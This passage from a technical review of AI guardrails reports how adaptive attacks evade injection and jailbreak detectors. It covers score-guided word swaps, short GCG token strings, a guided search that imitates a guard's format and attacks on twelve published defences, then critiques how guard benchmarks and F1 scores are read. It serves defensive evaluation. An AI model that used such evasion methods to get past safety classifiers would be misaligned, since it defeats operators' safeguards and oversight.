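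| Vijil Prompt Injection | 14.76% | 35.58% | 0% |
| Protect AI v1 | 95.18% | 24.36% | 1.29% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 62.91% | 12.98% | 10.26% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 2.76% | 12.66% | 0% |
| Protect AI v2 | 67.87% | – | – |

Protect AI v2's 67.87% is the most striking figure because the model had resisted most character noise. It had missed 103 of the 650 clean injections. Even if all 103 were among the 476 that the team attacked, they would account for only about 22 percentage points, so the attacks added at least 46.

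Over-blocking may partly explain Prompt Guard's strong result of 2.76%. In Li and Liu's tests, the same version flagged 73% of ordinary benign prompts. If a guard flags most ordinary text, swapping a few ordinary words will seldom change its classification. Hackett and colleagues didn't run the attacks on benign prompts, so their results can't confirm this.

Azure's low rate on jailbreaks isn't directly comparable with the others, because the attacks could use scores from every detector except Azure's. The team therefore used Protect AI v2's scores to rank the words, then sent the altered prompts to Azure. On injections, seven of the eight attack methods succeeded more often, by 0.8 to 10.3 percentage points, and the eighth succeeded 0.6 points less often. The larger gains are 40 or 50 of the 476 prompts, too many to be due to chance.

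On jailbreaks, six methods got more prompts past Azure, one got the same number and one got fewer. But no method gained more than three of the 78 prompts, the one that did worse lost two, and the average rose only from about ten prompts to eleven. Protect AI doesn't train version 2 on jailbreaks, which may be why its word rankings helped so little with them. The injection results are better evidence that withholding scores gives only partial protection when a similar open guard exists.

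### One to four optimised tokens

An attacker with full access to a guard can get past it with much smaller changes. Bassani and Sanchez adapted GCG to find short strings that make a guard let a harmful prompt through. Researchers had originally developed GCG to make language models comply with harmful requests. It needs the model's gradients, which show how each change to the text would affect the output, so it works directly only on a model whose weights the attacker has.

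| Guard | Clean | One token | Two tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 8% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0% | 15% | 40% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 54% | 95% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of 15 models | 7% | 44.5% | 78% | 96% |

Adding a single token got prompts past the guards 44.5% of the time on average, and adding four got them past nearly all the guards nearly every time. Training on such strings helped only against the shortest ones. IBM had included GCG strings in the training data for its Granite Guardian models, and those models missed between 8% and 41% of the prompts with one added token but at least 93% with four.

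The prompts are blatantly harmful, so a protected model would probably refuse many of them even if the guard let them through. Bassani and Sanchez think an attacker could plausibly find one string that defeats both the guard and the model, since the original GCG attack used 20 tokens against models alone, but they didn't test this.

### A search against a hardened guard

Kanwat tested his retrained version of Shieldstral on 50 harmful requests that the guard flagged when they were unaltered. One attacker worked through a fixed list of 684 attacks, and another used the guard's scores to decide what to try next. As a control, Kanwat ran the same kind of guided search but allowed it to add only ordinary harmless text, without imitating the guard's input format.

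| Attack | Original guard | Retrained guard | Retrained guard with special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of 684 attacks | 50 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Guided search, up to 300 calls | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Guided search, ordinary text only | 35 of 50 | 26 of 50 | Not run |

The guided search used fewer than half as many calls per request as the list and succeeded nearly twelve times as often against the retrained guard. Every successful attempt included one of 500 ordinary user prompts that the list did not contain, so part of the difference may come from those prompts rather than from feedback.

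Ordinary text also got 26 of the 47 requests past the guard. Blocking every imitation of the guard's format would not stop those 26, because the guard's score for a harmful request still depends on the harmless text around it. Retraining had reduced this weakness but not removed it. The first ordinary text the search tried got 6% of requests past the retrained guard, compared with 28% for the original, but with up to 300 tries the search got 52% past the retrained guard.

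On the other 21 requests, only the search that could imitate the format succeeded. Some of that weakness may come from a gap in the training data. In 34 of the 47 successes, the imitation came before the request, but only 162 of the 10,000 altered training examples that carried attacks or controls had an imitation in that position. Training on more positions might close that gap, but a new search could then find another gap.

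Putting special tokens around the content made almost no difference on fixed attacks, but it reduced the search's successes from 47 of 50 requests (95% interval 84% to 98%) to 34 of 50 (54% to 79%). Each figure comes from one training run. Kanwat also ran GCG with full access to the weights on 20 of the requests, and all 20 got past the version of the retrained guard that had no special tokens.

### Twelve defences with low reported rates

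Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, applied adaptive attacks to twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack it thought most likely to work: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search or human testers. The table shows nine of the twelve defences.

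| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 2% | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
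| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Separate guards | – | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate guard | – | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of an agent | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The attacker received the guards' verdicts and confidence scores. The rates for guards appear to count only attacks that also hijacked the protected model, which makes them stronger evidence than a guard's miss rate alone. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary workplace instructions, and the team argues that a detector could not flag them without also flagging harmless text much more often.

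PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the four guards, because Nasr and colleagues tested the twelve defences on different benchmarks and warn against comparing them. PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results in Liu's tests, so over-blocking may explain some of its resistance.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. They argue that a defence isn't secure in any lasting sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Operators may reasonably care whether an attack takes a day on a cluster or five minutes on a laptop, but the success rates don't show this. The team still recommends detectors as one layer of defence, because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks.

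More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human testers 100%. The human figure counts a case as a success if anyone in the group solved it, so it doesn't mean that a typical participant did better than the search.

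### Human testers against a laboratory's own classifiers

Anthropic has published much more favourable results for the classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty programme in which 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. No participant found one, but the prototype also refused many more harmless requests than later versions did.

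Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports one universal jailbreak of the first-generation system, found through a bounty programme, presumably in a later round. Those classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38% and computing costs by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents the successor, which combines separate classifiers with small probes that read the model's internal activations. Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding an attack that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. It refused 0.05% of production traffic.

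That refusal rate includes any correct refusals, so it isn't exactly a false positive rate. But nearly all production traffic is presumably harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much higher. It is far below the rates of the general-purpose guards tested elsewhere, partly because these classifiers cover a few rare subjects on which ordinary users seldom make borderline requests.

Anthropic's tests also use a stricter criterion for a successful attack than those of Nasr and colleagues, who count each case separately. An attack that drew full answers to seven of the eight questions would not count as a universal jailbreak. This criterion suits Anthropic's purpose, since someone trying to build a weapon needs answers to many questions, but finding no universal jailbreak doesn't mean that the classifiers blocked every harmful answer. Anthropic also tested its own product, and the testers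 had the system's replies to guide them, not the scores that helped Kanwat's search.

Testers can use the hours they spend to estimate roughly how much work a successful attack takes. If they find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,700 hours is consistent with a true rate of up to one per 570 hours (the one-sided 95% limit). Ten people working full time would put in 570 hours in under two weeks. A successful attack could take far longer on average, but 1,700 hours is too little testing to show it. The estimate also counts a beginner's hour the same as an expert's, though the two surely aren't equal.

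### Does some prompt always get through?

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

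In the version he posted in December 2025, Vassilev describes a guardrail as a checker C(T, p). It returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify. Let Γ be the set of prompts that a policy forbids. If prompts can have any length, Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with a harmless preface. The theorem states that for every checker there is a true statement T such that

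C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

The proof uses statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer outputs x", where x is a prompt in Γ. There are only finitely many programs that short, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. Suppose a program searches all prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some x, then outputs that x. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for a large enough n it is shorter than n bits. If it output an x, the confirmed statement would be false, because a program shorter than n bits would have output x. The program therefore never finishes, and the checker never confirms any of these true statements.

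Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't clearly establish this. The statement the checker cannot confirm is about the length of computer programs, and a guard can block a cake recipe without knowing the shortest program that prints it. The conclusion also fails for a guard that blocks every message, since that guard has a finite set of rules and no prompt gets past it. Such a guard is useless, but the theorem would have to require guards to let harmless messages through in order to exclude it, and it doesn't.

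Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. For such a system, a table with the right verdict for every possible prompt would in principle be a perfect guard. Nobody could build or check that table, and Vassilev notes that no organisation could test every prompt that fits. The obstacle is therefore a lack of resources rather than a limit of logic. His practical conclusion may well still be right, but the experiments by Kanwat, by Bassani and Sanchez, and by Nasr and colleagues support it more directly than his proof does.

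Even if every guard lets some prompt through, guards can differ widely in how hard that prompt is to find. Suppose one in 100 altered prompts evades one guard and one in a trillion evades another. An attacker who tries prompts at random will need about 100 attempts against the first guard. Against the second, at a thousand attempts per second, the search will take more than 30 years on average. To distinguish the two guards, a test must state how many attempts or how much time the attacker gets. It must also include guided searches, which can be far quicker than random ones.

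Vassilev similarly describes the goal, in an article from NIST, as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". His proof does not give attackers a method for finding exploits. He recommends having people constantly test for new attacks, updating the guardrails when they find some, and planning how to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds.

This reply can be put in rough numbers. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, the expected cost of a working attack is c/q. If the attacker can reuse it m times, and each use is worth v, the search pays when

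c/q < m × v

A better guard lowers q, and limits on queries raise c. If attackers can download the model's weights, c falls to the price of computing time. Attackers also benefit from reusing attacks. Vassilev warns that those who find a weakness in one company's system soon exploit it in others. Universal jailbreaks are especially valuable because a single one works for many requests.

Updates lower m, since an attack that worked before an update may fail after it. Their effect on q is less certain. Nasr and colleagues found that models trained on existing attacks were still vulnerable to new ones, and Kanwat's guard resisted the listed attacks but not the search. After an update, a tester can rerun the search with the same access and budget and compare the number of queries per success with the earlier result. If the old attack now fails but the search finds a replacement just as quickly,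 the update has only made the attacker search once more.

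## Reading scores on guardrail evaluation sets

Most guards have no published results against a guided search, only scores on evaluation sets (fixed collections of labelled items), so an operator choosing a guard may have nothing else to compare. In September 2026, Oblakov and colleagues published a comparison of 35 openly released guards on 44 datasets. Their report gives enough counts and error rates to recalculate several of the scores, and some of them mean something quite different from what they seem to.

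### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, or 1 − FNR. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean. If TP is the number of harmful items flagged, FP the number of benign items flagged and FN the number of harmful items missed, then

- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

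Precision and F1 depend on the class mix, the proportions of harmful and benign items in the set. With π as the harmful share,

F1 = 2π(1 − FNR) / (π(2 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR)

In the comparison by Oblakov and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B has an F1 of 0.80 on clean Russian requests and 0.89 on the same kind of requests with noise. A reader who saw only these scores would conclude that noise helps the guard. The published error rates and item counts reproduce both scores:

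| | Clean requests | Noisy requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 345 | 2,756 |
| Benign items | 4,234 | 3,599 |
| FPR | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| FNR | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Harmful items flagged (TP) | 317 | 2,343 |
| Harmful items missed (FN) | 28 | 413 |
| Benign items flagged (FP) | 127 | 180 |
| Precision | 71% | 93% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Both error rates rose, so the guard did worse on noisy requests. F1 went up because 43% of the noisy requests are harmful, compared with 7.5% of the clean ones, so false alarms make up a much smaller share of the requests the guard flags. If only 7.5% of the noisy requests had been harmful, the same error rates would have given an F1 of 0.69. Eleven of the 15 guards in the team's closer comparison have a higher F1 on the noisy requests than on the clean ones. F1 is suitable for comparing two guards on the same set, but not one guard's results on sets with different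 shares of harmful requests.

Papers also use "F1" for different averages. On clean requests, HiveTraceGuard-Pro's F1 is 0.889 for the harmful class, but its macro-F1, the average of the scores for the harmful and safe classes, is 0.939. The safe class is large and easy to classify, so it raises the average.

When a set contains few harmful items, a handful of verdicts can change F1 substantially. Oblakov and colleagues ran HiveTraceGuard-Pro on the same 945 replies, 61 of them harmful, with two different software set-ups. F1 was 0.756 with one set-up and 0.671 with the other, which produced 15 more false alarms and one more miss.

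Readers can sometimes calculate an error rate that the developer left out. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* reports that version 2 of the company's injection detector, tested on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside its training data, had an accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct) of 95.25%, precision of 91.59%, recall of 99.74% and an F1 of 95.49%. It gives no FPR, but these figures fit only one set of counts, about 10,085 attacks and 9,915 benign prompts, with about 924 of the benign prompts flagged. The FPR was therefore about 9.3%, which would matter more to most operators than the F1.

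### Sets that reward flagging everything

Some evaluation sets contain only attacks, so a guard that flags every text scores 100% on both recall and F1. Precision on these sets is always 100% because there are no benign texts to flag by mistake. F1 therefore equals 2 × recall / (1 + recall), which is higher than recall for any guard that misses some attacks. HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 91.0% of the requests in one such set, which gives an F1 of 0.953.

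Sets with a few benign items have nearly the same problem. A guard that flags everything has an F1 of

2π / (1 + π)

A guard that flags every item gets an F1 of 0.67 on a set that is half harmful and 0.95 on one that is 90% harmful. On XSafety, a public safety set, four of the 35 guards flagged at least 95% of the benign items. One of those four flagged every benign item and still has the highest F1, 0.960. The best F1 among the other 31 guards is 0.675.

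A guard that flagged everything would score 96.0 if about 92% of the items were harmful. That share fits the make-up of XSafety. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the dataset, describes 200 items for each of 14 safety issues, and most of the benign items probably come from the one issue that tests common sense.

Two more guards flagged every benign XSafety item but scored only 71.7 and 56.2. If they judged the same items, they flagged about 60% and 42% of the harmful ones, a lower rate than for the harmless ones. Even so, 71.7 is higher than the score of any guard with a usable FPR.

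Oblakov and colleagues avoid this problem in their overall ranking by scoring each mixed set with the harmonic mean of 1 − FPR and 1 − FNR, which is zero for a guard that flags everything. But the ranking still uses recall alone for the seven of its 19 benchmark groups that have no benign items.

### Overlap with the training data

HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 4,413 of 4,417 Russian prompt injections, a recall of 0.999 and the highest among 15 guards. At least 27.1% of that test set overlaps the guard's training data, because the team had used the public repository behind the test set as a training source.

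To find such overlaps, developers usually compare short runs of words. "Give me a recipe for sponge cake" contains five runs of three words, from "give me a" to "for sponge cake". If the training data contains "Give me a recipe for carrot cake", three of the five runs match, so the overlap is 60%. The developer counts a test item as overlapping if it matches exactly or if this share passes a chosen threshold.

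Oblakov and colleagues compared their test items with 736,803 training texts in this way. They checked the scan by planting known test items in the data. It found both the whole copies, which had 100% containment, and the copies with a fifth of their text removed, which had at least 70%.

The scan can't find translations because they share almost no words with the original. The team's English injection set is a translation of the same 4,417 items, yet its measured overlap is 0.07%. Character noise can also hide a copy. If a letter changed in every third word, no run of three words would still match. So a claim of "no overlap" rules out only copies in the same language with nearly the same spelling.

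It is harder to tell how much the overlap raised the score. Even if all four misses were among the roughly 3,220 items with no detected overlap, recall on those items would still be 99.9%. But those items come from the same repository as the training material, so the guard may have learned the repository's style and recurring templates. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's recall is only 0.88 on the English versions. This could reflect memorisation, but Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B has an even larger gap in the same direction (0.73 against 0.894), so the English versions may just be harder to detect.

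On other sets the overlap seems to have mattered little. It affects 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, an English moderation set, but removing the 199 exact matches changed F1 only from 0.8229 to 0.8230. In S-Eval, a set of jailbreaks, all the overlap was in one family of attacks, and removing that family lowered recall from 0.806 to 0.784. The team could run these checks only on its own guard. An NVIDIA guard has the highest F1 on Aegis-2.0 prompts, but it was trained on data partly derived from Aegis-2.0, and nobody has rescored it without the shared items.

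A guard can also score higher because the test data resembles its training data, even if it has seen none of the test items. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses 18 datasets of prompts, six of them entirely malicious and five entirely benign. If a developer mixes the datasets and sets aside a random part for testing, a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this by training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports that *When Benchmarks Lie* found AUC up to 8.4 points higher with ordinary splits than with this method.

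Papers often call a test "in-domain" if it uses the same dataset as training and "out-of-domain" if it uses a different one. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trains three versions of its guard, ARBITER, each on a different dataset, and reports clear gains out of domain. The out-of-domain results are more useful to an operator, whose traffic will match none of the three datasets. An operator can also deploy only one version, so the relevant figures are that version's scores on every set, not the best version's score on each.

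### Development sets and reserved sets

If developers test many versions of a guardrail on an evaluation set and keep the one that scores highest, its score will be partly luck, even if no item from the set is in the training data. Developers can avoid this by keeping a separate set that nobody uses until the guardrail is final.

Oblakov and colleagues used three of the evaluation sets for HiveTraceGuard-Pro to help decide which builds to accept, and did not record how often they consulted each set. They reserved a fourth set and ran the finished guard on it once. The table shows the results on replies, with 95% Wilson intervals for the FPR.

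| Set | Use | Safe replies flagged | FPR | Interval | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian robustness set | Development | 38 of 884 | 0.043 | 0.031–0.058 | 0.180 |
| Aegis-2.0 (English) | Development | 81 of 419 | 0.193 | 0.158–0.234 | 0.193 |
| Russian injection dialogues | Reserved | 40 of 71 | 0.563 | 0.448–0.673 | 0.224 |

With only 71 safe replies, the true FPR for this kind of text could be from 45% to 67%. But even 45% is about ten times the rate on the Russian development set, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

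The content of the reserved set probably explains much of this result. The set consists of replies to jailbreak attempts, many of which continue a role-play in character, and the labels count a reply as safe if it contains nothing harmful. The guard flagged safe replies at similar rates whether they went along with the user (18 of 31) or refused (22 of 40), so playing along did not trigger the flags. The guard also received each reply without the user's request, in a format that differs from the one recommended for deployment. The team therefore treats the result as a stress test and doesn't use it to estimate how much its development choices inflated the other scores.

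The share of harmful content missed changed much less. It was 22.4% on replies, close to the development figures, and 9.0% on requests, compared with 11.4% on the Russian development set. So there is no sign in the reserved set that the team had tuned the guard to catch only familiar attacks. The set does show that an FPR of 4% on one kind of reply may be a poor guide to the FPR on another. An operator running a text adventure should take the 56% seriously, while a bank's help desk might have an FPR closer to 4%.

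### Public prompts and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on public prompts, dropped from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that the guards' training data may have included the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results can't prove this.

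The different mix of harmful and benign prompts is another possible cause. The paper's totals imply 800 harmful and 500 benign public prompts, though its source counts add up to 100 more than its stated total. The new prompts were 135 harmful and 10 benign. A guard that lets nearly everything through would score much better on the public prompts than on the new ones, even if it had never seen either. The last column shows how many points each guard would have lost if its overall error rates on harmful and benign prompts had applied to both groups.

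| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Points lost | Loss expected from class mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 14 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 24 |
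| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5 |

The change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains nearly all of Llama Guard 3 8B's drop in score but hardly any of Qwen3Guard's. The totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public harmful prompts and between 29% and 36% of the new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points, which is too small to explain that drop.

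The reason for it is less clear, because the new prompts differ from the public ones in style as well as age. Many public prompts are blatant requests or well-known jailbreaks, while the new ones often present a request as research or company business. A fairer test of memorisation would add new prompts written in the style of the public ones. If a guard caught these but missed those framed as research or business, its problem would be the framing rather than memorisation.

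Some of the new "harmful" prompts also look harmless. Examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, a locksmith's apprentice asking how lockpicking works, and a bereaved customer asking for a late refund. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but a guard with a different policy could reasonably let such prompts through. The paper publishes only examples, so readers can't count how many of the misses involve prompts like these.

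Error rates on new prompts are a better guide to a guard's quality than the drop in its score on those prompts, which Young recommends as the main measure. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B has the smallest drop of the ten guards, but it correctly flagged only about half of all harmful prompts. A guard that flagged prompts by coin toss would do even better on this measure, with an expected drop of zero.

### Did a detector memorise its answers?

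Neves and colleagues conclude that version 2 of Protect AI's detector had memorised public data and failed completely on attacks published after its release. They compared it with GuardNet, their small detector for injections and jailbreaks. On their own set of 50 items, Protect AI's detector had an F1 of 1.000, but on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 200 items, its F1 was 0.000.

However, JBB-Behaviors doesn't contain the kind of attack this detector is meant to catch. *JailbreakBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the set, describes 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on the same topics. One harmful item is a request for a business model for a fake charity, and its benign counterpart is a question about businesses that have misused donations. Neither is an attempt to override instructions. Protect AI doesn't claim that its detector catches jailbreaks or plain harmful requests.

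An F1 of zero means the detector flagged none of the 100 harmful requests. It also flagged only 1% of the benign ones. An injection detector should flag neither kind, so it was right on almost all 200 items.

The claim about dates is doubtful too. *JailbreakBench* appeared in April 2024, the same month as the detector, and 45% of its harmful requests came from earlier datasets.

The perfect score on the first set isn't evidence of memorisation either. A language model wrote those 50 items, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that it may have reproduced well-known attack patterns. They didn't measure how much the items overlap with Protect AI's training data. The detector may have memorised similar attacks, or it may be good at recognising common phrasing. To find out, a tester would need new injections of the same type and difficulty, checked for overlap with the training data.

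The published F1 of 0.000 is also hard to reconcile with its table, which gives each detector's highest F1 over a range of thresholds. At a low enough threshold, any detector that returns a score will flag everything, which gives an F1 of 0.667 on a set that is half harmful. The 0.000 must therefore come from a fixed threshold or from a search that left out low thresholds.

### Thresholds chosen on the test set

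GuardNet scores an F1 of 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, only slightly above the 0.667 that a classifier would get by flagging everything. It caught 85% of the harmful requests and flagged 53% of the benign ones. Neves and colleagues used the threshold that worked best on those 200 items (0.80), not the one they had chosen elsewhere (0.65), although they call this a blind test.

On the paper's own 50 items, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased F1 from 0.77 to 0.92 with no change to the model. The paper warns that choosing a threshold on the final test set makes results look too good, and this applies to both figures. A reader should look for the threshold, the data used to choose it, and the result at that threshold on different data.

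*Poly-Guard* (2025) reports F1, recall and FPR from verdicts alone because several of the hosted guards it compares don't return a score. If one guard has both higher recall and higher FPR than another, these results don't show which would have higher recall at the same FPR.

### What the labels measure

Every score is calculated as if the labels were correct, even when a simple rule produced them. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a paper on guards for AI agents, examines datasets whose original code used the presence of a fixed role-play phrase as a proxy for whether a malicious prompt had "infected" an agent. In several of the datasets, the phrase appears in every positive item and in no others. In another file, only 86 of the 1,579 positive items contain it.

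The paper proves that a detector can have a perfect AUC of 1 against stand-in labels and any AUC from 0 to 1 against the behaviour they stand in for. Suppose a tester labels every text containing "banana" as an attack. A detector that searches for "banana" will score perfectly, whatever share of real attacks it catches. A high score on rule-made labels therefore needs checking against labels that don't depend on the rule.

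Human labels also vary. Oblakov and colleagues cite agreement of about 74% for Aegis-2.0, so a difference of one or two points between guards on that set may reflect how people labelled the prompts as much as how well the guards work. Oblakov and colleagues' own training corpus has no agreement figure because they took most of its labels from existing datasets. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 prompt sets, notes that JailbreakBench comes with 300 human-rated examples for calibrating its automated judge but reports no agreement figure for individual prompts.

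When harmful items are rare, even a few wrong labels can limit a perfect guard's score. Suppose 1% of the 4,234 clean Russian requests labelled benign were actually harmful. A perfect guard would flag those 42 requests and get an F1 of 0.94. A guard that made the same mistakes as the labellers would score higher.

### Overall rankings and single runs

In the ranking of 35 guards, each guard's overall score is the geometric mean of its scores on the 19 benchmark groups (the 19th root of their product). HiveTraceGuard-Pro came third with 0.7432, behind YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B with 0.7641 and SingGuard-2B with 0.7552.

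HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers wrote three of the 19 groups and used them during development. Oblakov and colleagues also report results for the 16 public groups alone, where the guard came fifth with 0.7153. The ranking doesn't reflect the guard's tendency to over-block. Across all the datasets, 25 of the other guards had a lower false positive rate (FPR), while only eight had a lower false negative rate (FNR).

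One very low score can sharply reduce a geometric mean. A guard that scored 0.95 on 18 groups and 0.001 on the last would have an overall score of 0.66. Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's version 2 are near the bottom of the ranking, with scores below 0.001, presumably because most of the groups test for harmful content that injection detectors aren't designed to detect. As with JBB-Behaviors, these scores reflect the guards' scope and shouldn't be used to judge how well they detect injections.

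One difficult group can also change which guard ranks first. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic text in which most guards flag nearly all the benign Russian replies, SingGuard-2B scored 0.435 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scored 0.108. If Qwen3Guard had matched SingGuard on that group alone, its overall score would have risen from 0.726 to 0.781, moving it from sixth place to first. One of the four datasets in the group has only 26 benign items.

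The team ran each guard once and gives no margins of error for the ranking. Third-placed HiveTraceGuard-Pro is ahead of fourth-placed Shieldstral by 0.0012, about a ninth of the standard deviation in F1 between HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training runs. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the order of third and fourth place isn't meaningful.

Scores also depend on how the test software handles answers it can't read, because a generative guard sometimes writes something other than a verdict. Young found that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and explicitly allowed 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so were presumably unreadable answers, which count as errors in the accuracy figures. Oblakov and colleagues instead leave unreadable verdicts out of the score, which can raise it but not lower it. In one case this removed 421 of 1,709 items. The practical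 effect depends on the application. One that used Granite and blocked every message without a readable verdict would have stopped about 87% of the harmful prompts.

The wording around the prompt can have a similar effect. Young tested five guards with seven templates, and ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A competitor's guard may therefore score poorly only because the tester used an unsuitable template. Developers have more reason to notice and fix this problem in their own guard than in someone else's.

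Developers' results on their own products can also differ widely from later results. Protect AI reports that version 2 caught 99.74% of attacks in its 20,000-prompt test, but Li and Liu found that it missed 51.4% of attacks in their test. Both figures may be correct because the tests used different attacks, but an operator who saw only the first would greatly overestimate how well version 2 detects attacks.

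### Common claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it still leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| "F1 is 0.89" | FPR, FNR and the numbers of harmful and benign items | F1 on traffic with a different class mix |
| "Catches 99.9% of attacks" | The FPR on similar benign items, and an overlap scan | Recall on attacks from other sources |
| "No overlap with the training data" | The scan's method, threshold and languages, and a check with planted copies | Whether translated, noisy or reworded copies were in the training data |
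| "Works on unseen data" | One run on a reserved set or on a dataset left out of training | Performance on kinds of content missing from that set |
| "Memorised the benchmark" | New items of the same type, difficulty and class mix, all within the guard's scope | The cause of the drop, unless someone can inspect the training data |
| "Robust to noise" | Both error rates on the same items, clean and altered | Performance under other kinds of noise |
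| "Better than guard X" | The same items, a suitable template for each guard, the same rule for unreadable verdicts, and recall at equal FPR | Whether the order would hold on an operator's own traffic |
| "First of 35 guards" | Scores for each group, repeated runs, and the ranking without the developer's own sets | Whether the guard suits an operator who needs only some of those groups |
| "Labelled by experts" | The policy they applied and how often they agreed | Whether their policy matches the operator's |
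| "Withstands attack" | A guided search with stated access and number of queries | Resistance to a longer search or a different method |
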